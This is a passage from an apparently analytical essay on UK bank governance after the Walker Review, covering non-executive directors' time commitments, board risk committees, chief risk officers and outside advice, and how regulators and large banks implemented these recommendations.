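Control of the agenda is a better reason for treating the chair and other NEDs differently, because a chair who hears something worrying can put it before the board. A full-time NED without a specific post has to wait for the next meeting or raise it with the managers, which is the interference Walker feared. But this difference points towards giving a NED with long hours a defined job, such as leading the risk committee. The Lords committee saw a case for a risk committee whose members would give significantly more time than ordinary NEDs, with pay and support to match.

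MPs on the Treasury Committee asked the FSA about another version, in which a senior independent director, or someone similar, would spend two days a week at the bank (about 90 days a year), have a full staff and manage the risk assessment department. Turner and Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, agreed that NEDs needed more resources, and Sants called for "fundamental reform". Walker's objection would apply to managing the department, which is executive work, but much less to the two days a week or the staff. Walker accepted that some NEDs would have to give "significantly more time" than others, but he set no figure for them between 36 days and full time.

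Others thought even his modest increase went too far. In *The Walker Review*, Sheppard (2009) quoted Matthew Fell of the Confederation of British Industry, who warned that longer hours would draw chairs and NEDs into executive decisions and make it harder for NEDs to monitor those decisions. The audit committee chairs at Bender's meeting had said much the same. But Ali Gill, an adviser whom Walker had consulted, told Sheppard that board posts at large financial companies were "pretty full-time" and that people had not treated them that way.

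Nobody in this argument produced evidence of when a director starts to behave like a manager. At three days a month, in a bank with tens of thousands of staff, the risk seems remote, and a non-executive is much more likely to know too little about the bank.

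## The board risk committee and outside advice

Walker wanted some of the non-executive directors to concentrate on risk. Recommendation 23 of his final report says that a FTSE 100 bank or life insurer should have a board risk committee separate from its audit committee. The committee would oversee the firm's current risks and advise the board on which risks to take in future. Recommendations 24 to 27 cover the executive who informs the committee, its use of outside advice, its part in acquisitions and its annual report to shareholders.

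The July draft recommended a board risk committee for every bank and financial institution. The law firm Herbert Smith replied that this might be too prescriptive for smaller firms, which could perhaps oversee risk well enough through their existing committees. Walker then narrowed the recommendation to the largest firms.

### Separating risk from audit

An audit committee mostly looks back, checking the accounts, the internal controls and whether managers have carried out the board's policies. A bank can judge some risks in much the same way, because it can estimate from experience roughly how many borrowers will stop paying in an ordinary year. But Walker thought the crisis had exposed boards to risks for which the past was a poor guide. For example, a market in which the bank borrows might dry up overnight, or an acquisition might bring in loans of a kind that nobody at the bank has handled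 before, and either could harm the bank before the next audit.

Audit committees also had too much to do, since new accounting and legal standards had added to their work. Walker suspected that some boards had come to treat risk as a compliance matter, aiming to meet the regulator's capital requirement while restricting the bank's borrowing as little as possible.

Walker wanted the new committee to concentrate on what he called "fundamental" risks. These were leverage, a shortage of cash, changes in interest rates, currencies and market prices, and the failure of borrowers or trading partners to pay. Computer breakdowns, breaches of rules and damage to the bank's reputation also mattered, but they needed different expertise and could take attention away from the fundamental risks.

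The work of the audit and risk committees cannot be fully separated. For example, how much a bank should set aside for losses on loans it has already made depends on what happens to the economy next. Walker therefore wanted the head of the audit committee to sit on the risk committee too, and told boards to "err on the side of overlap rather than underlap".

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales warned Walker that boards might delegate more of their discussion of risk than they should. The law firm Mayer Brown was also concerned that directors would come to regard risk as a matter for specialists. Walker replied that the committee only advises, and that the whole board is ultimately responsible for every material risk. Even so, a director who has not read the risk papers may assume that the committee has.

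### From risk appetite to a decision

An NED leads the committee and NEDs form the majority. The finance director attends as a member or a guest, and the chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who heads the risk function, is always present. The chief executive and the head of the committee decide between them whether the chief executive attends. Walker saw some merit in a discussion without the chief executive's "sometimes dominating presence", but a dominating chief executive may not agree to stay away.

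The committee starts with the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and kinds of risk the board is willing to take. A bank takes some risks, such as lending, to earn money, and accepts others, such as lawsuits, because they come with the business. Walker wanted risk appetite expressed in numbers as well as words. A board might limit the bank's leverage, its exposure to any one type of borrower, or the loss it would accept in a severe recession. When preparing its advice, the committee should use the Bank of England's and the FSA's published assessments of the financial system, which are a free source of outside input.

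The committee then tests the strategy against bad events. Suppose a bank's capital equals 4 per cent of its assets, and the board will accept losing a quarter of that capital, or 1 per cent of assets, in a housing slump. If a stress test shows a loss of 1.5 per cent of assets, the board can make the bank lend less, raise its capital to 6 per cent of assets, or openly accept a bigger loss. Walker also wanted directors to understand what would make the bank fail, and in November he added that they should be satisfied with how it would respond in those circumstances.

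The full board decides the bank's risk appetite and strategy. Executives run the bank within those limits, usually through their own risk committee. The board's risk committee stays out of day-to-day matters, but it also advises the remuneration committee on how to adjust executives' performance targets for risk, so that bonuses do not reward profits made by taking too much risk.

The risk committee depends on papers that part-time directors can absorb. Walker accepted that an audit committee probably needs a great deal of data, but he wanted the risk committee to receive a short account of the main themes. He rejected "a sequence of impenetrable slides" and thought a chief risk officer (CRO) who could not summarise the subject was "probably the wrong individual for the role". But short papers give more power to whoever writes them, because the committee is unlikely to discuss a danger that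 the CRO has missed or left out.

Walker's firmest instruction concerned new products. If a proposal leaves the committee or the board "uncomprehending or undecided", he wrote, "the launch should be delayed or abandoned". Normally a director who does not understand a paper has to think of a good question or keep quiet. Under this rule the executives have to make themselves understood, though it works only if directors admit when they do not understand. The instruction is probably the most useful sentence in the chapter for a board of non-specialists, but Walker put it in paragraph 6.17 and not in the chapter's five recommendations, so a bank could follow all five without adopting it.

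### The CRO's two reporting lines

Under Recommendation 24, the chief risk officer (CRO) covers the whole bank and is independent of the units that take the risks. Walker expected the CRO to judge whether new products and the prices of particular deals fit the board's limits, and to veto them where necessary. The bank's treasurer would manage its cash and borrowing from day to day, but the CRO would have the decisive say on the risks involved.

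The chief risk officer (CRO) reports to the chief executive or finance director, and also to the board risk committee. A CRO who disagrees with those executives can go directly to the committee's chair. Nobody can remove the CRO without the board's prior agreement, and the chair of the board or of the remuneration committee must approve the CRO's pay. RBS told Walker that it agreed with both protections.

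These rules would stop a chief executive from quietly sacking a troublesome CRO. They offer less protection against a chief executive who leaves the CRO out of meetings or understaffs the CRO's department. On a unitary board, the executives also help decide whether to remove the CRO, alongside NEDs who may trust the chief executive more than they trust the CRO.

### Paul Moore's alternative

Paul Moore, who was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS from 2002 to 2005, thought the CRO should not report to any executive. He had reported to the finance director, according to his memorandum, which is reproduced in Kamakura's *A case study in risk management failure*. Moore says he warned the board in July 2004 that the bank was "going too fast", and he believed he lost his job for challenging its policies. The journalist Ian Fraser reports that James Crosby, the chief executive at the time, later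 denied that HBOS had removed Moore for being "a source of challenge".

Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job* notes that the accountants KPMG did not attribute Moore's removal to his being too robust in his work. It also notes that in December 2004 the FSA found that HBOS's group risk function still lacked the necessary influence over the business. That finding matters more here than the reason for Moore's departure, because it shows that the people in charge of controls had too little power.

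In his submission to Walker, written with Peter Hamilton, Moore proposed that risk management, compliance and internal audit report to a dedicated non-executive director responsible for "Oversight, Assurance and Ethics". This director and the heads of the three functions would meet the FSA at least four times a year to review progress against an annual plan that the FSA had in effect approved. Moore and Hamilton wanted to reduce the personal risk to staff of "speaking truth to power".

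Walker answered that such suggestions seemed to come from "very specific circumstances". He thought the CRO was already ultimately accountable to the board, and that a CRO whom the executives ignored should go to the chair of the risk committee or of the board. The CRO should need to approach the FSA alone only in the exceptional case where both chairs also ignored the CRO.

This was a weak answer. Recommendation 24 makes sense only if chief executives sometimes want to get rid of a CRO, so Walker evidently thought the danger went beyond one bank. The main difference between the two schemes is that Walker's requires a worried CRO to go over the boss's head, which most people put off for as long as they can, while under Moore's the CRO already reports to the NED.

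A better argument against Moore's plan than Walker's is that an NED who manages three departments is doing executive work, which would take far more than 36 days a year. The other NEDs would also have to rely on that director to judge the performance of his or her own staff. Walker had rejected full-time NEDs for similar reasons, but he did not apply them to Moore's plan.

Moore's later evidence is a problem for both schemes. City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* quotes him telling the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards that NEDs on risk committees were "generally inadequate" and lacked technical expertise. A board could at least recruit one dedicated director for that expertise, whereas Walker's CRO depends on the head of the committee already having it.

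### How outside advice became optional

In July, Walker's Recommendation 25 called for the board risk committee to have access to outside advice and, "in the normal course, expect to draw on external input". By November, the committee only had to be "attentive to the potential added value from seeking" outside advice. The In-House Lawyer's *Walker Review* described the recommendation as "toned down", which understates the change.

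Removing the words about access made little difference, because the Code already gave independent directors the right to seek expert advice. Removing "in the normal course" made a large difference. Under the July wording, a board whose committee never took outside advice would have departed from the recommendation and, under comply or explain, had to say why. The November wording allows a committee to consider outside advice briefly, decide against it and still comply.

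Walker changed his reasoning to match. In July he wrote that the balance of argument favoured seeking the best available outside advice, and that "erring on the side of taking external advice" was most consistent with the board's duty of care. In November he wrote only that taking advice "might be seen as" most consistent with that duty.

Walker had reservations from the start that a bank's risk strategy is so sensitive that any adviser must be completely discreet, and that regular second-guessing by outsiders might undermine the CRO's relationship with the committee. In November he added that good advice might not be available, and that in many cases the best would come from the bank's own staff. He also stressed that a board cannot delegate its concerns about risk to an adviser, "however insightful and prescient the advice". The insurer Aviva had told him that each committee should decide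 case by case.

A board cannot delegate its responsibility to outside advisers, but that is no reason to avoid their advice, since it cannot delegate its responsibility to the CRO or the auditor either. A more serious objection is that few people understand the risks of a very large bank unless they work for it, for a rival, or for a firm that hopes to sell it something.

Walker trusted internal advice only if the risk function was independent of the executive. A CRO who reports to the chief executive or finance director is only partly independent. The risk function is least likely to be independent in a bank with a domineering chief executive, which is also where the committee most needs a second opinion.

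The worry about undermining the CRO may even support the July wording, because a CRO would have less reason to take offence at advice that the risk committee sought every year. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee had suggested a standing arrangement of this kind.

### What the advisers were for

Despite his retreat, Walker kept a "reasonable presumption" that high-quality outside advice would help a board that could get it. He pictured the adviser as a sounding board who would question the executives' papers, confirm them or fill gaps in them, and summarise the central issues for the non-executive directors.

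The adviser's task was to examine the stress tests, particularly whether the bank had considered a wide enough range of unlikely but very damaging events. Bank staff tend to test for events already in their models. They may work out what happens if house prices fall by a fifth but never ask what happens if investors stop buying mortgage bonds altogether. An outsider who has seen another bank run out of cash is more likely to ask. One chair told Walker that such advice was valuable because it contributed to "insomnia in the board risk committee".

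Walker linked this to reverse stress testing, in which a bank starts from its own collapse and works back to the events that could cause it. He acknowledged that advice could not guarantee that a bank would survive a wholly unforeseen shock, and that there was a limit to the risks any single firm could identify. Many experts shared the banks' assumptions before 2008, and an adviser who did so would have offered little beyond reassurance.

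The choice of adviser therefore matters. Moore and Hamilton asked Walker to rule out the bank's auditor because of the conflict of interest, but he did not write this into Recommendation 25. His report does include a code of conduct for consultants who advise on executives' pay. Under the code, they accept no fees that depend on the packages executives receive, and they tell the remuneration committee what other work they do for the company. He proposed nothing similar for risk advisers, although their mistakes could cost far more.

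Under Recommendation 27, a bank's annual report should include a separate risk report covering the main risks in the bank's strategy, its appetite for them and an outline of its stress test results. The risk report should also name the committee's members and state how often they met, whether they took external advice and, if so, from whom. Shareholders could then see whether the adviser was also the auditor, but not what the adviser had said or why a committee had consulted nobody. Barclays Global Investors, a fund manager, supported the report but feared that banks would repeat the same "boilerplate" every year. Walker decided against a shareholder vote on the report until companies had more experience.

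HSBC later went beyond anything in Recommendation 25 by making outsiders members of a board committee.

### Acquisitions

Walker was firmer about advice on large deals. Investment bankers often receive their full fee only if the deal goes through, so a banker who advises against the deal gives up most of that fee. Walker warned of a "heady mix of enthusiasm" between such an adviser and the chief executive.

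Walker wanted the board to decide first whether an acquisition, within a set price and terms, is likely to be in the company's long-term interest. Only then should it let the executives and their bankers start work on completing the deal. Under Recommendation 26, the risk committee makes sure that the board has a due diligence appraisal (an investigation of what it is buying) before it makes the first decision. The committee should use "independent external advice where appropriate and available". Walker added the word "independent" in November, tightening the wording on acquisitions while he loosened Recommendation 25.

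RBS's purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007 shows the problem Walker faced. According to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the information ABN AMRO supplied that April amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD", and RBS had little success in getting more non-public information. The FSA considered this clearly inadequate for the risks involved. Yet its lawyers saw almost no chance of punishing anyone, partly because no code set a standard for adequate due diligence and partly because RBS had done about as much as other bidders do in contested takeovers.

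Even without the papers that ABN AMRO refused to hand over, an independent adviser with no stake in the deal could have told the RBS board that it knew too little to go ahead. Recommendation 26 does not cover what a board should do after such a warning. Walker wanted banks to drop products their directors did not understand, and the same rule would have made even more sense for buying a bank the directors could not inspect.

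Walker returned to the subject in December 2011, when he and Bill Knight advised the Treasury Committee on the FSA's findings. According to Mortgage Solutions' *TSC* (2011), they recommended that the supervisor encourage boards to seek independent external advice on acquisitions. They also thought it unsatisfactory that a British bank could make an acquisition without the FSA's specific agreement. A supervisor who has to approve a deal can ask whether the board took advice and what the advice was, which is much harder for shareholders to learn from an annual report.

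### Which banks already had a committee

When the July draft came out, Phil Rivett of the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers said that a board-level risk committee was "already best practice", as quoted in The Global Treasurer's *UK FS Industry Responds Positively to Walker Review* (2009). Deloitte's figures for Walker, from 2008 annual reports, show that half of the FTSE 100 banks had such a committee, compared with 63 per cent of the insurers and 19 per cent of all FTSE 100 companies.

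The half seems to be three banks out of six, including Standard Chartered, which had a single committee for audit and risk. Only Barclays and Lloyds had the separate committee that Walker recommended. His report also lists the committees of three smaller banks.

| Bank | Board committee for risk | What happened in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Separate | Stayed independent without state capital |
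| Lloyds | Separate | Took state capital |
| Alliance & Leicester | Separate | Santander bought it |
| Northern Rock | Separate | The state nationalised it |
| Standard Chartered | Combined with audit | Stayed independent without state capital |
| HSBC | None | Stayed independent without state capital |
| RBS | None | Took state capital |
| HBOS | None | Lloyds took it over |
| Bradford & Bingley | None, but one for managing the balance sheet | The state nationalised it |

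Excluding Standard Chartered, three of the four banks with a separate risk committee took state capital or lost their independence, as did three of the four without one.

Eight banks are too few to show much anyway. Only two, Barclays and HSBC, survived the crisis on their own. If both had had a risk committee, the table would look like good evidence for Walker, but that would happen by chance about one time in five (6 of the 28 possible pairs). Statistical studies of many more banks are a better test.

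Northern Rock had a risk committee and failed, while HSBC survived without one, so a committee is neither necessary nor sufficient for a bank's survival. These cases don't show whether a committee improves a bank's chances of survival, because the list doesn't include when each board set up its committee or what the members did.

Classifying banks by whether they had a board risk committee can also mislead. HBOS counts as a bank without one, but it had risk committees for its divisions. Moore told The Independent that the NED who chaired the retail banking committee had admitted to having no real idea how to do the job. The official report on the bank's collapse, as summarised in MinterEllison's *Governance lessons from the new report on HBOS's demise*, found that only one of its twelve NEDs had a background in banking, and that he joined in May 2007. HBOS could therefore have met Recommendation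 23 with a committee of NEDs who had no banking background.

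## How the recommendations were enforced and how far banks complied

Walker could not compel banks to follow his recommendations. He offered them as best practice, and in Annex 14 of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks and other financial industry entities* he listed who should implement each one. For those on directors' time and the board risk committee, he named both the FRC, whose Code applied to all listed companies, and the FSA, whose handbook applied to banks and other financial firms. He wanted new primary legislation only for the disclosure of high pay.

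Annex 14 already omits the figures, referring to "an appropriate amount of time" for the chair and an "increased time commitment" for the other NEDs. The FRC and the FSA were free to choose their own wording, and within a year each chose wording without a number.

| Walker's final recommendation | FRC's Code, 2010 | FSA's handbook, from May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| The chair of a major bank gives it about two-thirds of his or her time | "Sufficient time", with an estimate in the job specification | "Adequate time" |
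| Several NEDs give at least 30 to 36 days | "Sufficient time", with the expected time in the letter of appointment | "Adequate time" |
| A separate board risk committee | Optional | Guidance, aimed mainly at FTSE 100 banks and insurers |
| The risk committee considers outside advice | Directors can take independent advice at the company's expense | The board and committee stay alert to the need for expert advice |

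### Why no number of days survived

The FRC decided first, and in December 2009 it declined to put minimum times into its Code because most respondents to its own review had opposed them for companies outside finance. The respondents argued that a board might want someone whose other job limited their availability, and that small, simple companies needed less of their directors' time. The FRC could have written a provision for banks alone, but it wanted one Code with no special provisions for any industry.

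That was a fair answer for a non-bank such as a supermarket, and it left the question of banks to the FSA. For other companies, the FRC gathered its existing provisions on directors' availability under a new main principle in *The UK Corporate Governance Code* (2010), that all directors should be able to give the company "sufficient time". Under "comply or explain", companies may depart from the Code's detailed provisions if they explain why, but the Listing Rules oblige them to apply the main principles. The duty to give enough time was therefore formally firmer than anything Walker had proposed, but a board can hardly breach it because the board decides how much time is sufficient.

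The FRC took more from Walker's ideas about behaviour. Another new main principle makes it part of the NEDs' role to "constructively challenge" proposals on strategy. The 2010 Code also calls for FTSE 350 companies to have an outsider help evaluate their boards at least every three years, and to put all their directors up for election every year. Walker had insisted on annual election only for the chair. He thought behaviour mattered more than organisation, so the FRC arguably kept the part of his report that he valued most, though it is also the hardest part for an outsider to check.

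In January 2010 the FSA issued a consultation paper, *Effective corporate governance* (2010), which restated the Walker Review's figure of 30 to 36 days and agreed that chairs and NEDs of major firms needed to give substantial time. But the FSA proposed to check only whether candidates could give the time that the firm had specified in their terms of appointment. If a bank had asked for 15 days, a candidate with only 15 days available would have met that test.

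The FSA received 55 responses on this point, and nearly all supported some guidance. Some wanted it to be much firmer, because they thought an NED needed at least three days a month even for the basic duties. Others feared that 30 to 36 days would become the yardstick for every financial firm, including small, low-risk ones. A few objected to any guidance, arguing that an NED's contribution is what matters and that the FSA should not second-guess "two sophisticated parties".

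In September 2010 the FSA published its final rules in a policy statement, also called *Effective corporate governance* (2010). Its supervisors would consider whether a chair or other NED had "adequate time" for the role, and could take into account how the firm had worked out the time required. This improved on the January proposal, since a supervisor could now find the firm's own figure too low. Respondents had asked the FSA to explain its thinking on a minimum, but it did not say what it would regard as too low.

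The worry about small firms does not justify leaving the number out. The FSA could have limited a number of days to FTSE 100 banks and insurers, which it singled out in the same document's guidance on risk committees. It also accepted that closer vetting had put off a few potential NEDs, but thought the benefits of that vetting and of Walker's recommendation on time outweighed the loss. Since it was already willing to ask for more time despite that loss, naming an amount would have done little further harm.

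### Risk committees move from guidance into law

The FSA went further on risk committees but did not require them. In new guidance, it told firms to consider appointing a chief risk officer and setting up a board risk committee, and named FTSE 100 banks and insurers as the kind of firm that should have both. One respondent found this too permissive, while others complained that it took away a firm's freedom to choose. The FSA replied that neither the officer nor the committee was mandatory and that each firm should decide in consultation with its supervisor. The guidance probably still put considerable pressure on major banks, because a bank without a risk committee would have to defend that choice to its supervisor.

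Someone also suggested firmer guidance for firms whose failure could damage the whole financial system. The FSA answered that its rules dealt with what was appropriate for the firm, and that a firm which managed its own risks well should not endanger others. This was an odd assumption for a bank supervisor to rely on in 2010, when the state owned most of RBS. Walker had reasoned similarly about shareholders and the public.

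The FSA gave the chief risk officer (CRO) much the same protection over pay and dismissal as Walker had recommended. But it left each board to decide whether the CRO should have a veto, because a general rule might weaken the board's collective responsibility. Some respondents wanted the FSA to approve any dismissal of a CRO, so that it could find out whether the bank was punishing the CRO for using a veto. The FSA said only that this would not be helpful.

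Moore and Hamilton's idea of an NED for "oversight, assurance and ethics" also came up again, now with a time commitment of two or three days a week, or roughly 90 to 135 days a year. This is close to what Walker expected from a chair. The NED would pick out what the other NEDs needed to consider, which would save them time but give one person great influence over what they saw. The FSA promised to look at the proposal again in its work on culture.

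The FSA's text on outside advice is in one respect stronger than Walker's. Walker asked the committee to be attentive to the possible value of external advice, while the FSA told the board and committee to make sure they received whatever expert advice they needed, though the expert could be one of the bank's own staff. For acquisitions, the FSA asked the committee to oversee and challenge due diligence but left out Walker's reference to independent external advice. It also left out his instruction to delay or abandon a product that directors did not understand.

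European law then made a risk committee compulsory for significant banks. Article 76 of CRD4, the banking directive that took effect in 2014, requires all its members to be non-executives. Walker had asked only for a majority and would have let the finance director be a member. The same article gives the committee access to external expert advice "if necessary and appropriate". This restored the right that Walker had deleted from his July draft, but not the expectation that a committee would normally use it.

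The FRC never made a separate risk committee a general requirement for listed companies. Its 2024 Code still lets the audit committee review risk instead. The main change in that edition is that the whole board has to declare whether the company's most important controls were working at the end of the year, starting with financial years that began in or after January 2026.

### Interviews for proposed directors

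Because directors needed the FSA's approval, it could ask candidates how much time they would commit before they joined a board. It began interviewing candidates for senior posts more systematically in 2008 and had held 332 interviews by January 2010, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Outlines Latest Steps To Address Corporate Governance* (2010). The candidate withdrew in 25 cases, or about 8 per cent.

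That figure is hard to interpret because the FSA normally told a firm and its candidate privately if it was inclined to refuse, and many then withdrew or changed the application. Some of the 25 may therefore have dropped out to avoid a refusal, and others for unrelated reasons. The figure also excludes people whom firms never proposed because they expected the FSA to object, and it doesn't show how many candidates had too little time.

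An interview lasted about 90 minutes. The panel usually consisted of supervisors and specialists, joined by one of the FSA's senior advisers on governance for the most important posts at the largest firms. The panel could test the candidate's knowledge of the market, the relevant regulation, and the firm's strategy, risks, finances and governance. It could also ask whether the candidate's other commitments left enough capacity for the role. The FSA normally wrote to successful candidates with its understanding of their priorities for the first few months, and sent the firm a copy.

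A candidate who knew little about the industry could still pass if the other NEDs knew enough and the firm had a plan to train the newcomer. This matched Walker's view that a proven leader could learn banking on the job. Some respondents worried that the FSA's interest in experience and qualifications would fill boards with similar people and reduce challenge. The FSA thought it could avoid this by considering the board as a whole. The worry is serious because a supervisor that helps to choose directors may prefer people who share its assumptions, and before 2008 the FSA shared many of the banks' assumptions.

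From May 2011 the FSA also required separate approval for the chair, the senior independent director and the heads of the audit, risk and remuneration committees. An ordinary NED who was to become chair had to be approved again. The FSA expected this and similar changes for executives to lead to about 730 extra applications and about 438 extra interviews a year. It put the total cost to firms at just under £1 million a year, far less than the cost of a bank failure.

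Directors who already held these posts did not have to apply for the new approval. All five chairs of the banks discussed below had taken office before May 2011, so their banks only had to notify the FSA. Some of these chairs may have been interviewed when they were appointed, but the new approval did not automatically give the FSA an occasion to ask them how many days they worked. The FSA relied instead on its regular supervision, which for major banks included more meetings with NEDs. It also expected board minutes to show clear evidence of debate and challenge. Minutes are useful evidence, but a company secretary who knows what the supervisor is looking for can write them to show it.

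According to Actuarial Post's *Delivering effective corporate governance*, Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, warned that there had been less progress on governance than on banks' capital and liquidity, and that this needed urgent attention.

### Limits on other directorships

CRD4 instead addressed the problem of time by limiting how many directorships a director could hold. Since July 2014, directors of significant banks have been limited to either one executive and two non-executive directorships, or four non-executive ones. The bank's own seat counts towards the total. Several posts within one group count as a single directorship, and posts at charities and other non-commercial bodies do not count.

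The PRA copied these limits into its rulebook, together with a general rule that no director should hold more posts than is appropriate for the person and the firm. The limits were still there in May 2024, after Britain had left the European Union.

Such a limit is easy to enforce because anyone can count directorships. But it is a poor measure of time because it counts the chair of a FTSE 100 company the same as an ordinary director of a small one. The table applies Walker's figures to some combinations that the limit allows. It assumes 225 days for a full-time executive job, 150 for the chair of a major bank, 30 for any other seat on a bank board and 25 for an ordinary non-executive post elsewhere.

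| Posts held | Days a year | Share of a 225-day working year |
|---|---|---|
| Bank chair and three ordinary non-executive posts | 225 | 100% |
| Bank NED and three ordinary non-executive posts | 105 | 47% |
| Bank NED, full-time executive elsewhere and one ordinary non-executive post | 280 | 124% |
| Bank chair and chair of two other companies at 75 days each | 300 | 133% |

A bank chair could therefore fill the whole working year without breaking the limit, and have no days to spare if two of the companies ran into trouble at once. The limit also allows a full-time executive of another company to sit on a bank's board, a practice Myners questioned in 2009. It mainly rules out people with five or more directorships. Some of them probably gave their banks too little time, but the limit does little to achieve the two-thirds commitment.

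The FRC's Code has tightened in a different way, through its rules on outside posts. The 2010 edition said that a board should not let a full-time executive director chair another FTSE 100 company or hold more than one non-executive post at such companies. It set no similar limit for chairs and other NEDs, who only had to disclose their other significant commitments and tell the board of changes. Since 2018, directors have needed the board's approval before taking on another outside post, and the annual report has had to explain why the board allowed any significant one. The 2024 Code keeps both provisions. Board members may find it awkward to refuse their chair's request, but they have to give shareholders a reason if they approve a significant post.

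### The Senior Managers Regime

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted a full-time chair to be the norm and a regime that made individuals answer for particular responsibilities. Only the accountability regime became law. Regulators were still consulting on the details in July 2015, when the FCA published *Strengthening accountability in banking*, and the Senior Managers Regime took effect at banks in March 2016.

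Under the regime, the chair, the senior independent director and the heads of the main board committees need the regulators' approval as senior managers, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area one of them is responsible for, the regulators can penalise that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first required senior managers to prove that they had taken such steps. The government reversed this shortly before the regime began, so the regulators have to prove that the manager did not take them.

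This means a chair faces a personal risk instead of a set number of days. A chair who may have to defend his or her conduct years later has a reason to visit the businesses, read the papers and turn down another large post. This incentive could work better than a fixed number of days because it grows when the bank is in difficulty and the chair needs to do more. But it could also encourage a chair to spend the extra time building a record of reasonable steps rather than understanding the bank.

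Ordinary NEDs do not need approval as senior managers, but they must follow basic rules of conduct and can be fined for breaking them. Wiles reports in *PRA fines former NED for Individual Conduct Rule breaches* that the PRA fined George Hambro, a former NED of Wyelands Bank, £72,000 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. The breach concerned the bank's capital, its large exposures and its conflicts of interest with the GFG Alliance, a group of companies with close ties to the bank. The PRA also fined the bank's former chief executive, as Allen & Overy describes in *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps*.

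Wyelands was a small bank that repaid its depositors and closed, so the case is only a limited guide to how the regulators would treat the chair of Barclays or HSBC. It does show that they will judge a part-time director on the quality of his or her work. Walker's critics argued in 2009 that this mattered more than the number of days worked. However, a fine comes too late to help the bank, while a minimum number of days applies from the start.

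In July 2025 the Treasury, the PRA and the FCA consulted on making the regime cheaper and quicker to operate. The Treasury wanted to halve the burden on firms. The proposals covered areas such as approvals and paperwork, and did not revive the idea of a minimum time commitment for chairs or NEDs.

### What five large banks did

Two of the five banks in the table had a separate risk committee in 2008, and all five (Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Standard Chartered and RBS, which became NatWest Group in 2020) had one by 2013, before European law required it. The table also gives the main outside posts that the banks' chairs held at the end of 2009, a month after Walker's final report.

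| Bank | Separate risk committee in 2008 | Separate risk committee in 2013 | Chair at the end of 2009 | Chair's main outside posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Yes | Yes | Marcus Agius | BBC (non-executive) |
| HSBC | No | Yes | Stephen Green | BASF (supervisory board) |
| Lloyds | Yes | Yes | Sir Win Bischoff | Eli Lilly and McGraw-Hill (non-executive) |
| RBS | No | Yes | Sir Philip Hampton | Anglo American (non-executive) |
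| Standard Chartered | No, combined with audit | Yes | Sir John Peace | Burberry and Experian (chair of both) |

It is hard to know how much the Walker Review contributed to the three new committees, because the crisis had frightened bank boards and the FSA was pressing for the same change. But the banks acted while such a committee was still only recommended, which suggests that comply or explain, backed by a supervisor, can work well for something as visible as a committee.

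Banks' record on chairs' time was more mixed. HSBC's 2009 annual review described its chair as full-time, which exceeded Walker's two-thirds, but the bank had not changed anything to satisfy Walker. Green had been its chief executive before he became chair, and his successor, Douglas Flint, had been its finance director. Both were executive chairs, so they gave the bank all their working time but lacked the distance from management that Walker expected of a chair. HSBC did not appoint a chair from outside until Mark Tucker took over in 2017.

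At Standard Chartered, by contrast, Peace was chair from 2009 to 2016 while also chairing Burberry throughout and Experian until 2014, so for about five years he chaired three large listed companies at once. If he worked 225 days a year and gave the bank Walker's 150, he had about 37 days for each of the other two. That is possible, since a fashion company and a credit-data company may need less of a chair's time than a bank with operations across Asia and Africa. But it left no spare days, and Walker had expected the chair of a major bank to have little time for other business.

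No rule prevented Peace from chairing all three companies. The FRC's Code had advised against one person chairing two FTSE 100 companies, but the FRC removed that provision in 2008, the year before he became Standard Chartered's chair. The European limit of four non-executive directorships would also have allowed his three. He could have promised to put Standard Chartered first in a crisis, as Walker wanted, but Burberry and Experian would then have had to accept that their chair might be unavailable.

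The days expected of other NEDs are easiest to follow at HSBC. Its annual report for 2013 gave the expected time as 30 to 36 days a year, the same as Walker's range. This applied to its NEDs in general, not just to "several" of them, so HSBC was closer to the stricter July draft than to the final recommendation. Its reports for 2014 and 2015 instead gave a minimum of about 30 days. A director who gave 30 days would have met either version, so the change may have made little practical difference, but it removed the upper figure at a time when the bank's directors had a lot of work.

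HSBC's figures do not show whether the other four banks asked for as much time. The 2010 Code required the expected time to appear in a non-executive director's letter of appointment, not in the annual report, so a bank could follow the Code without publishing a figure that investors could readily compare.

### Stated and actual hours

Even a published figure is only the time the bank expects a director to give. A director who has agreed to 30 days may give 20 in a quiet year and 60 in a bad one. Walker's norm of 25 days was a rough estimate. The respondents who told the FSA that the job needed at least three days a month were giving an opinion about how much time it should take, not reporting time spent.

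Shareholders had limited means of checking whether NEDs gave the time they had promised. Under the FRC's 2010 Code, anyone could read an NED's letter of appointment, which set out that commitment, at the company's registered office during business hours, or at the annual meeting and for 15 minutes beforehand. Shareholders could then look in the annual report for the number of board and committee meetings and who attended them.

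Meetings take up less than half of the time that Walker wanted directors to commit. A director who attends ten full-day board meetings and six half-day committee meetings a year spends 13 days in them. The attendance figures in the annual report therefore cover 43 per cent of the expected time if the letter of appointment specifies 30 days, and 36 per cent if it specifies 36. A director could have a perfect attendance record while skipping nearly all of the reading, training and visits to the business that should fill the remaining days, and which Walker most wanted to increase.

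The Code's other checks relied on boards to report on themselves. Each director's annual evaluation should cover the time he or she gives, and when an NED stands for re-election, the chair should confirm to shareholders that the director remains committed to the role. A chair who is recommending a colleague for re-election is unlikely to report that the colleague's attendance has been poor.

Compliance with more concrete provisions is much easier to measure. The FRC could cite Deloitte's finding that 93 per cent of FTSE 100 companies had enough independent directors in 2009 to meet the Code's standard, compared with 67 per cent of the next 250. Nobody could have produced a similar figure for "sufficient time", because the Code did not define it and companies did not have to report the hours their directors worked.

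Banks' use of outside advice is almost as hard to trace. Walker wanted each bank's risk report to state whether the committee took external advice and from whom, but in Annex 14 he left this recommendation for the government to consider. The European rules that accompanied CRD4 made banks disclose how many directorships their directors held, whether they had a separate risk committee and how often it met, but not whether the committee had consulted anyone outside the bank. A bank that mentions no adviser in its annual report may have used none, or may have chosen not to disclose it.

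In 2023 the FRC proposed asking companies for better evidence about directors' time. Their annual reports would list each director's significant appointments and describe how the director had enough time for the role alongside them. The FRC dropped the proposal that November, along with more than half of the other changes it had planned for the 2024 Code.

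## Bank failures and scandals after 2009

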